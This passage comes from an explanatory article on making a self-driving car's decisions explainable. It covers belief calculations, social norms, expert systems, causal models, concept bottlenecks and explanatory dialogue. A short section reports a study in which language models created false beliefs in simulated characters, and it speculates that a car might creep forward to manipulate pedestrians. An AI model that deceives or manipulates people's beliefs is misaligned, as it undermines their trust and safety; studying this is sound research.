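| The person looks towards the car | 0.90 | 6 | 5 | Continue |
| Nothing about where the person is looking | 0.75 | 0 | 5 | Slow down |
| The person does not look | 0.60 | -6 | 5 | Slow down |

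The last two rows cover different cases. If a lorry had blocked the camera's view of the person's face, the belief would have stayed at 0.75. If the camera had seen that the person was not looking, the car would have counted this as evidence against the person giving way. The car slows down in both cases, so it can truthfully tell the person: "I kept my speed because you looked towards me, and I took that as a sign that you would wait. I would have slowed down if you hadn't looked."

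This calculation keeps the safety score for slowing down at -1 whatever the person does. A more realistic score would get worse as the person becomes less likely to give way. If a collision at the lower speed scored -10, the safety score for slowing down would still be -1 at a belief of 0.9, and the threshold would fall only slightly, to about 0.867. None of the decisions in the table would change.

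The explanation can be true even if the car was wrong to take the person's look as a sign that they would give way. Some people look at a car because they are about to step out in front of it. If only 45% of people who give way look first, rather than 60%, the car's belief that the person would give way should have been 0.87, and it should have slowed down. An engineer therefore needs to know how close the decision was and where the percentages came from, while the person with the bicycle probably wants the shorter explanation.

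### What people expect at a crossing

If the encounter happens at a marked crossing instead, pedestrians expect drivers to stop. Fewer of them wait for a car, so the probability of giving way starts at 0.25. If a look is still three times as common among those who give way, seeing one raises the odds from 1:3 to 1:1, a probability of only 0.5. Continuing then has an expected collision penalty of 20 and a total value of -10, so the car slows down.

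The car might explain, "I slowed down because people at a marked crossing expect me to stop, so they often step out." This is a cultural explanation, because it refers to what other people expect of the car. But the car could have reached the same decision from a table showing that 25% of people give way at crossings and 75% elsewhere. In that case, it should say only that it slowed down because people are less likely to wait at crossings. For the cultural explanation to be accurate, the software needs a separate estimate of what the person expects, and changing that estimate must be able to change the decision.

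Programmers can also code the convention as a rule. Researchers have built many normative agents, which explicitly account for social norms, often by adding norms to societies of BDI agents. Dazeley and colleagues note that these researchers typically avoid environments that change and include real people.

A car with the rule "Stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing" would behave much like the car that predicts what pedestrians will do. An engineer could tell them apart by testing what each does when the waiting person clearly waves it through. The predicting car might drive on, but only if such a wave is more than 21 times as common among people who give way as among people who don't. The car with the rule would stop anyway, and its explanation should cite the rule. Whoever wrote the rule would have to explain the reason for it, as with Uber's choices in Tempe.

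Agents can also learn conventions by trial and error. A robot trained in Australian shopping centres might learn to step left because stepping right led to collisions. If it then explained that people expected it to step left, it would be describing why the habit worked, but it may never have represented those expectations. There would be better evidence that it represents them if it switched sides in the United States after seeing which way people walked, before bumping into anyone. Even then, it could just be predicting their movements.

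### Explaining a favour

Some social behaviour goes beyond following rules. *Empathic Autonomous Agents* (Kampik et al., 2019) defines an empathic agent as one that considers the interests of everyone its actions might affect. The agent does what is best for itself only if everyone else finds the result acceptable. Otherwise, it aims for the best total result for the group, while still considering what each finds acceptable.

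Suppose the car stops to let someone cross even though the car has right of way. An explanation based on the car's own interests would miss the reason it stopped. In *Explaining Sympathetic Actions*, Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren set out five options for an agent that does someone a favour. The examples here are for the car.

| Type of explanation | What the car might say |
|---|---|
| None | (The car stops silently.) |
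| A clue | "After you." |
| That it is doing a favour | "I'm letting you go first." |
| Why, citing a norm | "Road users should look out for each other." |
| Why, citing a consequence | "You would have had a long wait otherwise." |

In a pilot, 19 people played a bargaining game with a robot. In each of six rounds, one player proposed how to split 100 coins and the other could reject the offer, and the roles alternated. The robot made generous offers, and only some participants heard it explain itself. The researchers counted the coins and the rejected offers, and asked participants how nice the robot was.

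Those are reasonable ways to study how people respond to an explanation, although 19 is a very small sample. They don't test whether the explanation is true. The last two rows of the table give different reasons for the same favour, and both might be false for a robot programmed only to share coins generously.

### Do language models understand minds and norms?

A language model is an appealing choice for an actor model because it is trained on text describing far more social situations than a programmer could write rules for. Recent experiments suggest that identifying what someone thinks is often the easy part of modelling them.

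Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three fairly small open models on short stories. Llama-3.1-8B correctly identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers. Reminding the model of the mental state raised its prediction score to 63.2%, which means that much of the problem was failing to use what it had already recognised.

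This is a serious problem for social explanations. A model could generate a true statement that someone had not seen the car, then predict their behaviour as though they had. The statement would not explain the prediction or any decision based on it.

Larger models also show the gap. In *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), 14 models answered questions about real counselling and persuasion conversations. Most scored at least 80% when inferring what a speaker believed, wanted or felt. The researchers then gave the models only a description of the speaker's mental state and asked which of four continuations fitted it. Most scored near or below the 25% expected from guessing, although Gemini 3 Pro scored about 83%. This second task is rather artificial, because a car would normally have information about the situation as well as the inferred mental state, and the models did better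 when given more of the conversation.

Games test whether a model can act on its predictions. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models play an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round. When the researchers had it predict the employer's choice first, it averaged 27.8, about as much as the human players. Without this help, GPT-5 did about as well as people, and in a version of rock-paper-scissors it outperformed them by adapting to how deeply its opponent reasoned.

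In the same study, Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it made a prediction first, but its predictions were right less often than chance. This is a reason to be cautious about using stated predictions as explanations. It also means that good results are weak evidence that an agent understood the other player.

An AI system can know a convention without following it. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes an experiment with a game in which two players want to attend the same concert but prefer different composers. Taking turns is a fair solution. GPT-4 could explain this when asked, but did not take turns when it played.

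Tests of how well AI models reason about social norms give mixed results. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 98.75% of questions about five norms correctly from text and 92.5% from images. The models tested did worse on metanorms, which are norms about enforcing other norms. *Where Norms and References Collide* (2026) tests whether models can use a norm to work out which object somebody means. The models did this inconsistently unless the researchers told them the relevant norm. This is a reason to give a car's AI system the local traffic conventions explicitly. An engineer can then also edit those conventions when checking an explanation.

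Local knowledge matters because the same gesture can mean different things in different places. *VideoNorms* (2025) provides a dataset for testing whether models understand norms from speech and body language in two cultures. *NormAct* (2026) tests whether an agent follows an unstated norm while carrying out an ordinary task, which is closer to what a car has to do than answering questions about etiquette.

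Models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro may well have closed more of these gaps. Higher scores would still leave the explanation problem open, because none of these tests checks whether a model can correctly explain how a norm or another person's beliefs changed its own decision. At the social level, CEMA and AXIS at least show how to investigate this for vehicles in a simulator. At the cultural level, research has concentrated on whether agents know and follow norms, and it gives designers little guidance on how to verify an explanation such as "I did this because you expected it".

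### When the aim is to change someone's mind

Systems that act to change what people believe are the hardest to explain. In 2021, Dazeley and colleagues knew of no attempts to explain them. Language models have since become quite good at changing people's beliefs.

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, asked six models to make characters in a simulated building believe certain things. The models had to move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that each character saw only what was needed, and could not persuade the characters by talking to them. One goal might be for Liam to believe that a clock is in the cupboard after someone has moved it. Other goals involved what one character believed about another's beliefs.

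GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its performance varied more between settings than theirs. Both people and models were worse at creating false beliefs than true ones. Slater and colleagues consider this a good sign for alignment, but it seems a weak one, because creating a false belief also requires hiding the truth. The models may have been worse at deception without being less likely to attempt it.

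Explaining an action in this experiment is fairly easy, because the researchers wrote down the belief that the model had to create. Nobody writes down such beliefs for a self-driving car. Suppose the car creeps forward at a junction and a pedestrian steps back. The car may have moved to make the pedestrian believe that it would not stop, or it may have learned that creeping forward saves time, without representing what pedestrians believe.

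Engineers could first repeat the scene with a pedestrian who is facing away. If the car creeps forward just as often, it probably isn't signalling. If it creeps forward only when someone is watching, it may be tracking what the person believes, or it may have merely learned to respond to a visible face. The engineers could then show the car a pedestrian who is watching but has clearly decided to wait. A car that creeps forward to change people's minds would have no reason to do so here, so if it still does, "I was letting you know that I wouldn't stop" is probably the wrong explanation.

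## Joining the parts through represented knowledge and reasoning

A passenger who asks why the car did not give way wants one answer, but the methods for explaining its parts give different kinds of results: motion contributed 0.25 to the detection score, the safety weight was 1, the person had a 90% chance of giving way, and the car had right of way. Listing these facts would not tell the passenger how they fit together or which of them made a difference.

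Parts that do the same job can describe it differently. In *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded the decisions of three rule-based driving planners in simulation. One planner's records covered gaps and acceleration, another's also covered lane changes, and the third's listed candidate paths with scores. The researchers converted them all into records with slots for the scene, the constraint in force, the candidates and the decision.

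That was a fairly easy case, because all three planners choose a path for a car. A broad explanation has to connect perception, goals, other people and social rules, so it needs terms that all these parts share and a record of what depends on what.

### What the expert systems left out

MYCIN, an expert system from the 1970s, advised doctors on treating infections and could explain its questions by citing its rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example in which MYCIN asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences. When the doctor types WHY, MYCIN replies that the answer will help determine whether the patient is immunosuppressed. When the doctor types WHY again, it replies that this is relevant to whether the patient has received steroids. After a third WHY, it explains that steroids would suggest particular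 bacteria as the cause of the patient's meningitis.

Another rule was not to prescribe tetracycline to children under eight. MYCIN could cite this rule but could not justify it. The drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, but nobody had put that into the program because it wasn't needed to prescribe correctly. There was also no medical reason for much of the order in which MYCIN asked questions. Often it was just trying rules in the order people had entered them. Clancey found these gaps when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students.

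Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, addressed the same problem in a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. In informal trials, medical staff asked questions such as why the program recommended temporarily reducing a dose. The program could not answer because its programmers had used the medical reasons to write the code but did not include them in it.

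Swartout's replacement, XPLAIN, kept those reasons in a domain model and a set of domain principles. The model held causal facts, such as that low potassium and digitalis can both cause the same dangerous heart rhythm. The principles held general methods, such as reducing a drug's dose when the patient has a condition that makes the drug more dangerous. An automatic programmer combined the two to write the dosing program and recorded how it derived each step. When XPLAIN requested a patient's potassium level, it could therefore explain what low potassium does and why it would require a smaller dose.

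XPLAIN also labelled the steps that were only record-keeping, so it could leave them out of explanations. Gao and colleagues did much the same 45 years later when they removed loop counters and temporary data from their planners' records.

This approach takes more work than writing rules alone, because someone has to enter every causal fact and specify how the facts combine. For instance, a patient may have both low potassium and high calcium. Each calls for a smaller dose, but the separate rules don't specify whether to reduce it once or twice. For digitalis, the answer is twice. There is also no natural place to stop adding facts, and Clancey points out that a full justification of the tetracycline rule would soon involve the theory of chemical bonds.

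The Uber car in Tempe shows why the extra work can be worthwhile. A MYCIN-style explanation would be that the car did not brake immediately because its software suppressed action for one second. An XPLAIN-style explanation would add that the designers wanted to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres, but it would not show that the rule was a good one. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993), Clancey came to see such justifications as after-the-fact records of why someone wrote a rule, which help people interpret and improve it but do not prove it correct.

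### Five ways to represent reasons

Designers can now choose from several forms of represented knowledge. Each suits different questions.

| Form | Question it suits | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Ontology and knowledge graph | "What did you take me for, and which rules apply to me?" | Agreed definitions, and updates when new cases turn up |
| Rules from inductive logic programming | "What do you generally do in cases like this?" | Labelled examples and background knowledge |
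| Formal argumentation | "Why did that reason not count?" | Every argument, and which arguments defeat which |
| Structural causal model | "What would you have done if I hadn't looked?" | An equation for each dependency |
| Minimal reasons | "Which facts were enough to settle it?" | An exact description of the decision procedure, and a solver |

An ontology defines types of things and how they relate, and a knowledge graph stores particular facts in those terms. The car's ontology might define a pedestrian as any person on foot, including one pushing a bicycle. If the graph records that object 17 is a person on foot pushing object 18, a bicycle, a reasoner can infer that object 17 is a pedestrian and that the rules about pedestrians apply. MYCIN lacked even basic knowledge of this kind. According to Clancey, nothing in it stated that *E. coli* is a bacterium.

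An ontology might have helped in Tempe, where the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian, but only if the car had first recognised her and the bicycle as separate objects. It would have given the car's parts a common vocabulary, but it would not have explained why the car drove on.

Inductive logic programming learns rules from examples, using facts and rules that people have already written. Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) demonstrated it in *Explanation as a process* with a small network of facts about living things. From 16 examples of who would or would not track down whom, the software learned two rules: carnivores track down herbivores, and herbivores track down plants.

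To explain a single case, the software builds an explanatory tree from its proof. For example, Bobby tracks down a dandelion because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. The user can then ask why Bobby is a herbivore and continue down the tree until they reach a plain fact, such as that Bobby is a rabbit, where the software can show a picture. The user can also go back up the tree, or ask what "tracks down" means in general and see the rules that define it.

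The same method could learn from the car's logs that people usually give way if they look towards the car and are not at a crossing. But real logs contain mistakes and exceptions, while Finzel and colleagues assumed their examples had no errors and left out exceptions such as cannibals and carnivorous plants. They had also not yet tested the explanations on users. The tree stops at facts such as "the person looked towards the car", so the methods for explaining perception are needed to show how the car detected them.

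Formal argumentation represents a decision as a set of arguments, some of which attack others. In the standard version, which Phan Minh Dung published in 1995, an argument that nothing attacks is accepted, and an accepted argument defeats whatever it attacks. An argument also becomes acceptable if accepted arguments defeat all its attackers. The car might have these three:

- "Slow down, because someone is approaching the lane."
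- "There is no need to slow down, because the person looked at the car and is giving way."
- "The look means little, because people at marked crossings expect cars to stop."

Away from a crossing, the argument about crossings does not apply, so the argument about the look defeats the one for slowing down. At a marked crossing, the argument about crossings defeats the one about the look, so the argument for slowing down is no longer defeated.

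Argumentation frameworks suit people who want to object, because they can see which argument defeated theirs and attack it. Wijekoon and colleagues note that developers also use these frameworks to structure the conversation itself. But a basic framework has no numbers, so it cannot show that the car's belief of 0.9 was only just above the 0.875 it needed to continue.

### A causal model of the whole decision

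A structural causal model can include these numbers. It has variables and an equation for each variable that depends on others. To answer a "what if" question, an engineer fixes one variable at a new value and recalculates everything that depends on it.

The car's decision depends on whether it detected the person, whether the person looked towards it, who had right of way, and the safety weight $w$. The look and the right of way affect the decision through $p$, the car's belief that the person will give way:

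$$\frac{p}{1-p} = r \times \ell$$

Here $r$ is 3 if the car has right of way and 1/3 at a marked crossing. The value of $\ell$ is 3 if the person looks towards the car and 1/2 if the person does not. If the car has detected the person, it continues only when

$$10 - 40w(1-p) > 6 - w$$

The left side is the value of continuing and the right side is the value of slowing down. If the car has not detected anyone, it continues. The table changes one fact at a time.

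| Change | Belief that the person gives way | Value of continuing | Value of slowing down | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 6 | 5 | Continue |
| The person does not look | 0.6 | -6 | 5 | Slow down |
| The encounter is at a marked crossing | 0.5 | -10 | 5 | Slow down |
| The safety weight is 2 | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | Slow down |
| The car does not detect the person | None | Not calculated | Not calculated | Continue |

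The look, the right of way and the safety weight were each a necessary cause of the car continuing. They belong to the social, cultural and disposition levels respectively, though the right of way counts as cultural only if the car represents what people expect of it. The car would also have continued if it had not detected the person, so "I detected you", though true, does not help explain why the car kept its speed.

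The joint model can also answer questions that neither the actor model nor the goal system could answer alone. Suppose the passenger asks whether a more cautious car could ever have continued. With a safety weight of 2, the car would have needed a belief above 0.925. To reach that, it would have needed a signal more than about 4.1 times as common among people who give way as among people who don't, and a look is only three times as common. Without the look, the car would have continued only if its safety weight had been below 4/15, or about 0.27.

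The same model can produce minimal reasons. A minimal reason is a set of facts that guarantees the decision whatever the other facts are, but no longer does so if any fact is removed from the set. If we consider only the settings in the table, the car had one minimal reason for continuing: the person looked, the car had right of way and the safety weight was 1.

Now suppose the car detects someone at a marked crossing who does not look, and its safety weight is 2. It slows down, and this time there are three minimal reasons. Once the car has detected the person, the crossing, the missing look and the higher weight would each be enough to make it slow down. The explanation "I slowed down because you didn't look" would give a sufficient reason but could mislead the person, because the car would also have slowed down if they had looked.

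Four facts have few enough combinations to check by hand, but a network that takes a whole image as input has far too many to list, and exact solvers struggle with large networks.

These equations match how the hypothetical car's software chooses. If a single network went straight from camera images to steering, engineers would have to estimate the equations from its behaviour, and they might get them wrong. Engineers do not always have to write the equations themselves, because causal models can also be learned, and Baier and colleagues include learned causal models among the main methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents.

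The model also covers only the car's decision. It could not be used to work out whether the car would have hit the person if they had not looked, because that also depends on how they would have moved and how quickly the car could slow down. It also doesn't determine which one of the three true causes to mention, which depends on who is asking and what they already know.

### Whether "pedestrian" means pedestrian

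All these forms of knowledge rely on symbols such as "pedestrian" and "looked towards the car". If a network's "pedestrian" output responds to something other than pedestrians, the explanation can be false even if the reasoning is flawless. The problem of connecting symbols to what they stand for is called the symbol grounding problem.

The problem is acute in neurosymbolic systems, in which a neural network recognises concepts and fixed rules draw conclusions from them. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its developers train it only on whether stopping was correct. The network could learn to report a red light for either one, and the car would still stop every time it should. But its explanation for stopping for a pedestrian would then cite a red light that was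 not there.

Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut, which is when a system reaches the right conclusions through the wrong concepts. More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity, and tests of the car's decisions do not expose the shortcut. The shortcut becomes dangerous when someone reuses the concepts with a new rule. For example, a new rule might let the car pass a red light in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. A network that reports pedestrians as red lights would find no pedestrians, and the car could drive into a pedestrian.

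The network could also swap the two names completely, or report both concepts whenever either is present. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) shows when such swaps account for every possible shortcut in yes-or-no concepts. They do not for the rule about pedestrians and red lights, because swapping the names cannot turn a report of one concept into a report of both. A repair limited to finding swapped names would therefore miss some errors.

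Engineers can sometimes find the ambiguity before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats this as a logic puzzle of checking whether the rules leave each concept only one possible meaning. Engineers can also train several networks and compare their concepts. If the networks agree on when to stop but disagree about where the pedestrians are, the decisions alone did not determine what the concepts mean. Agreement on the concepts is weaker evidence that their meanings are settled, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

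The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training images. This is expensive, and Marconato and colleagues warn that in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts. Some developers use a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, to do the labelling instead.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on concept bottleneck models, which are networks that first score a list of named concepts and then use the scores to make a prediction. One task was to decide whether a computer-generated picture contained a red pill, using 42 concepts such as shape and colour.

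A bottleneck model trained with correct concept labels scored 0.99 out of 1 for both its final answers and its concepts. Another, trained with the help of CLIP, a vision-language model, scored 0.96 for its answers but only 0.31 for its concepts. Its answers were usually right, but explanations based on its concepts would have been mostly wrong.

The results varied a lot with the images and the labelling model. On photographs of birds, Grounding DINO found about 90% of the concepts present, and about 97% of the concepts it reported were correct. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably label the artificial pictures much better than CLIP did. Developers would still have to check the concepts separately, since good final answers are weak evidence that the concepts are right.

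### Concepts that carry extra information

An explanation based on an accurate concept can still mislead because of leakage, in which the concept's score carries information about something else. Suppose a bottleneck model scores "looked towards the car" at 0.91 for people away from crossings and 0.93 for people at crossings. Both scores mean yes, but the next stage can use the difference to work out whether the person is at a crossing. The explanation "I kept my speed because you looked" would then leave out part of the reason.

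One test for leakage is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images, so that they no longer carry information about each image, and retrain the model. A model that relies only on what its concepts mean should then do no better than chance, which is 10% accuracy on a task with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) presents a design that showed no sign of leakage in this test or a second one. A design that learns without human concept labels leaked strongly.

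A low leakage score does not prove that the explanations are true, however. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs and found that the concepts in one of them leaked almost no extra information, because that design made its predictions from the image rather than from its concepts.

Most researchers want to eliminate leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) gives the usual reason, that leakage makes models harder to interpret and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage has to ignore useful information.

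Espinosa Zarlenga's evidence comes from models that identified bird species using 22 named concepts. One model could use only those concepts, while another also had 500 unnamed values that it could fill with any useful information. Both recognised the named concepts about equally well, but the model limited to them identified 47.6% of the birds correctly, compared with 73.3% for the model with the extra values.

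The leaky model also used its named concepts much as the stricter model did. For each species, its five most heavily weighted values included on average 4.3 of the stricter model's top five. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared about 4.5. Correcting the leaky model's concepts by hand still improved its predictions, but only because its training had included examples with the correct concepts filled in.

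This is a good argument for using such models, but it does not make their explanations complete. The leaky model gained about 26 percentage points from information that none of its named concepts expressed. An explanation could truthfully cite wing colour and bill shape as evidence for a species, but it would also have to acknowledge other features that the model could not name. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that these explanations are partial and considers them useful anyway.

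A birdwatcher might well agree, but the person with the bicycle has more at stake. The car's engineers should therefore first try adding any missing concepts, such as whether there is a crossing. If the car still needs information outside its named concepts to predict who will give way, its explanation should include that fact.

### Having a language model draft the knowledge

Expert systems were expensive largely because people had to write all the knowledge by hand. Language models can now draft definitions, rules and arguments quickly, but the drafts may contain mistakes or contradict each other. Developers therefore pair language models with a formal reasoner, a program that works out exactly what follows from a set of statements. An early example was Logic-LM, introduced by Liangming Pan and colleagues in 2023. A language model translates a problem into logic, and a solver draws the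 conclusion. If the solver cannot run the translation, the model uses the error message to revise it.

For the car, a language model might draft the rules "Stop for anyone waiting at a marked crossing" and "Continue if the person has looked towards you and is waiting." Both seem reasonable, but a solver would find that they conflict when someone waiting at a marked crossing has looked towards the car. The engineers would then have to decide which rule takes priority and, if they follow XPLAIN's example, record why.

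The solver cannot check whether a rule is true. If the language model turns "people usually wait after looking" in the source into "people always wait after looking", the solver may derive every conclusion correctly from a false premise.

Gao and colleagues reversed the roles of the two kinds of software. Their rule-based planners supplied the reasoning, and a small language model with camera input learned to write a similar account of a scene before predicting the car's path. On simulated scenes, this reduced the average error in the three-second path prediction by 45% with three cameras and 52% with eight, compared with training on the paths alone. Short accounts worked nearly as well as detailed ones, so most of the benefit seems to come from the basic structure of the decision.

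The researchers describe the reasoning as tied to the motion by construction. That is true of the planners, whose calculations chose the paths in the training data, but the language model only learned to imitate the planners' accounts and paths. Its more accurate driving suggests that writing the account helps, but the reason in the account could still differ from the actual reason the model chose the path.

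In the hypothetical car, it would be safer for the language model to propose rules before the car goes on the road, with engineers and a solver checking them. When someone asks for an explanation, the facts about the scene should come from the log and the "what if" results from the causal model. The language model can then put these into words, but it should not add details the car never recorded, such as a wave or a glance.

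## Conducting an explanatory conversation

The car's causal model contains several true reasons for not giving way, and a language model can put any of them into plain words. The designers still have to decide which reasons the car gives, which it gives first, and when it should stop explaining.

### Why not give every reason at once?

Dazeley and colleagues wrote one answer that covered every level. It said that the car perceived the pedestrian with the bicycle, was staying in the right lane for its exit, believed the person would give way, and thought the person would expect the car to continue because it had right of way. They rejected this answer because a good explanation should cite few causes, apply to many events and fit what the listener already knows. This one stays the same whatever the listener knows. It also breaks the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should say only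 as much as their listeners need.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of giving people explanations at two levels together. They had 124 people with no training in AI watch a reinforcement learning agent play a simple strategy game. At each of 14 decisions, the agent had to attack one of four objects. Participants predicted its choice and then saw what it did. One group also saw heat maps of what had influenced the agent's neural networks, which are reactive explanations. Another saw bars showing how much reward of each type the agent expected from each option, which are disposition explanations. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

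At the end, participants described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions. People who had seen both explanations scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). People also seemed to learn different things from the two kinds of explanation. The agent wrongly predicted penalties for hitting its own side even when it attacked enemies, and all eight people who noticed this flaw had seen the reward bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was about to die, ten had seen the heat maps. However, the paper reports no test comparing both explanations with only one, so the reward bars alone might have worked nearly as well.

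At three of the 14 decisions, however, the group with both explanations made the worst predictions and the group with neither made the best. In one of these, people without explanations correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the least health, while people with both explanations tried to take everything into account. At every decision, having both explanations added more time than the sum of what each added alone. People with both ran out of time 17 times, compared with ten for the other three groups together. Anderson and colleagues conclude that these people were overwhelmed. This is plausible, but they inferred it from timing and comments and did not measure mental load directly.

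Leaving out one kind of explanation also caused problems. At another decision, everyone who saw only the reward bars predicted wrongly, apparently because they didn't realise how much the agent focused on its own health. Anderson and colleagues suggest letting people ask for more explanation when they need it.

For the hypothetical car, it makes sense to first drop any fact that made no difference to its speed, such as the nearby exit or the detection of the person. That leaves the three necessary causes: the person's look, the right of way and the safety weight. Which of these to mention depends on what the listener doesn't know. The person with the bicycle knows about the look, but probably doesn't know that the car treated it as a sign of giving way.

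### The conversation loop

Dazeley and colleagues propose spreading the explanation over a conversation:

1. **Interpret the question.** The system uses a model of the person's knowledge to work out what they want to know. This is necessary because "Why did you not give way?" fits any of the four main levels.
2. **Check the question's assumptions.** If one is false, the system corrects it, which may be all the person needs.
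3. **Answer at the highest relevant level.** This is the highest level that fits the question, played a part in the decision and has not yet come up.
4. **Watch the response.** If the person asks for more detail or looks confused, the system moves down a level. If they change the subject, it starts again with the new question.
5. **Stop at quiescence.** The person has no more questions because the explanation now fits their view of the world.

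The person can also ask for a meta-explanation of any answer. Dazeley and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation may end without quiescence, because the person rejects the explanation, becomes frustrated or moves on.

An explanatory conversation starts at the highest level because people usually explain each other's behaviour that way, and because a high-level answer implies some of the lower-level ones. If a car explains that it expected a person to let it continue, the listener can infer that the car detected the person.

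### Two conversations about the same encounter

Suppose the passenger asks why the car didn't give way to the person pushing the bicycle. The passenger is assuming that there was such a person and that the car detected them. The car logged a detection score of 0.70, above the threshold of 0.5, so the assumption is correct. If the car keeps a separate estimate of what other people expect, it can begin its explanation at the cultural level: "I had right of way, so I assumed the person expected me to continue."

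The passenger asks whether the person showed any sign of waiting. The car moves down to the social level and answers, "They looked towards me, so I thought they would wait. Otherwise I would have slowed down." The passenger then asks whether it was worth the risk. At the disposition level, the car answers that slowing down would have been safer but taken longer, and that its settings favoured saving time. If the passenger asks how sure it was, the car can reply that it put the chance of the person giving way at 90% and needed more than 87.5% to continue.

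These answers are true, but the first could mislead a passenger who stops listening there. Right of way alone would have put the car's belief at only 0.75, and the car would have slowed down. Following the rule of starting at the highest level therefore left out a necessary cause. A better opening would cover two levels in one short sentence: "I had right of way and the person looked towards me, so I expected them to wait."

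Now suppose the detector picked up the person's shape but not their motion. The score was 0.30, so the car did not detect a pedestrian. The same question then rests on the false assumption that it did, and the car should go straight to the reactive level: "I did not detect a pedestrian there, so I did not consider giving way." If the passenger asks why, the car can explain that it registered a shape but no motion, and would have detected a pedestrian if it had registered both.

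Here, "I had right of way" would be true of the road but false as a reason for the car's action, because the car had not evaluated who had right of way. The car should also not suggest that it would have stopped if it had detected the person. With the same look, right of way and safety weight, it would still have continued. A passenger could easily draw the wrong conclusion from "I did not detect a pedestrian", so the car should address this if the passenger asks what better sensors would have changed.

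Assumptions can also be partly true. The Uber car in Tempe detected the woman but never classified her as a pedestrian, so neither conversation would have fitted the case. An explainer would have had to report that the software detected her and how it misclassified her.

### Dialogue rules and behaviour trees

A formal dialogue system treats a conversation as a game whose rules list the moves each side can make, such as asking, explaining, challenging or conceding, and the replies that each move permits. For example, if the passenger challenges an answer, the rules could require the car to give evidence or withdraw it. Developers often draw the possible conversations as a state diagram, in which each state has a fixed set of next steps. The diagram is easy to check, but adding a new kind of question may mean reworking much of it.

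Wijekoon and colleagues instead use behaviour trees, which game developers and roboticists use to control characters and robots. A tree has action nodes, which perform steps such as asking a question or running an explanation method, and other nodes that control what runs next. A sequence node runs its branches from left to right until one fails, while a priority node runs its branches until one succeeds. A condition node checks whether the system should enter a branch.

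The 2021 loop fits this structure well. The car could have a priority node with a branch for each of the four main levels, from cultural down to reactive. Each branch would first check that its level affected the decision and had not already been discussed. The branch would succeed if the person was satisfied. Otherwise, the tree would try the next level down. If the car had not detected anyone, the checks on the three upper branches would fail, and the tree would go to the reactive answer.

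Wijekoon and colleagues' tree also has a branch for disagreement. The chatbot asks what the person objects to, offers a clarification, and returns to the person's needs if these have changed. If no prepared explanation answers a question, the chatbot records it so that designers can add one. Designers can replace one branch without rebuilding the rest, but the tree needs more computing than a state diagram because many branches have to stay ready to run. The researchers' sample conversation about an X-ray is evidence that the tree works as software, but not that it helps clinicians.

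### Finding the smallest correction

The car can use model reconciliation to work out which fact the listener is missing, which neither dialogue rules nor a behaviour tree can do. The method compares the system's model with its estimate of the person's model. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for robots that plan a sequence of actions. If the robot's plan looks wrong to someone, the robot searches for the smallest set of corrections to that person's model that would make the plan look right.

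One example is Fetch, a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, or it may topple over. Its plan for delivering a block is to pick the block up, tuck, move and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk thinks tucking is a waste of time. The smallest correction to that person's understanding is that moving requires a tucked arm.

More formally, let $M_R$ be the robot's model, $M_H$ its estimate of the person's model, and $\pi^*$ a plan with the lowest possible cost in $M_R$. The corrections turn $M_H$ into a new model, $\hat{M}$. An explanation is complete if

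$$C(\pi^*, \hat{M}) = C^*_{\hat{M}}$$

where $C(\pi^*, \hat{M})$ is the cost of the robot's plan in the corrected model and $C^*_{\hat{M}}$ is the cost of the best plan in that model. In other words, the person can no longer think of a better plan. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model, so the robot can't make something up because it would be convincing.

The smallest explanation may stop working when the person learns more. Suppose they find out that Fetch also has to lower its body before moving, but don't know that tucking the arm does this automatically. The plan would then seem to be missing a step. To prevent this, the robot would have to say from the start that tucking also lowers its body. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further true correction can undermine it. Such explanations are longer, so designers have to choose between brevity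 and robustness.

The same idea works for the car. Suppose the passenger wrongly thinks that the person never looked towards the car and that the car was heading for a later exit. Only the look affects whether the car slows down, so the smallest correction is "The person looked towards me." If the passenger also thinks the safety weight was 2, the car has to correct that belief too, because a car with that weight would have slowed down even though the person looked. The person with the bicycle already knows about the look and needs a different correction: "I take a look towards me as a sign that you will wait."

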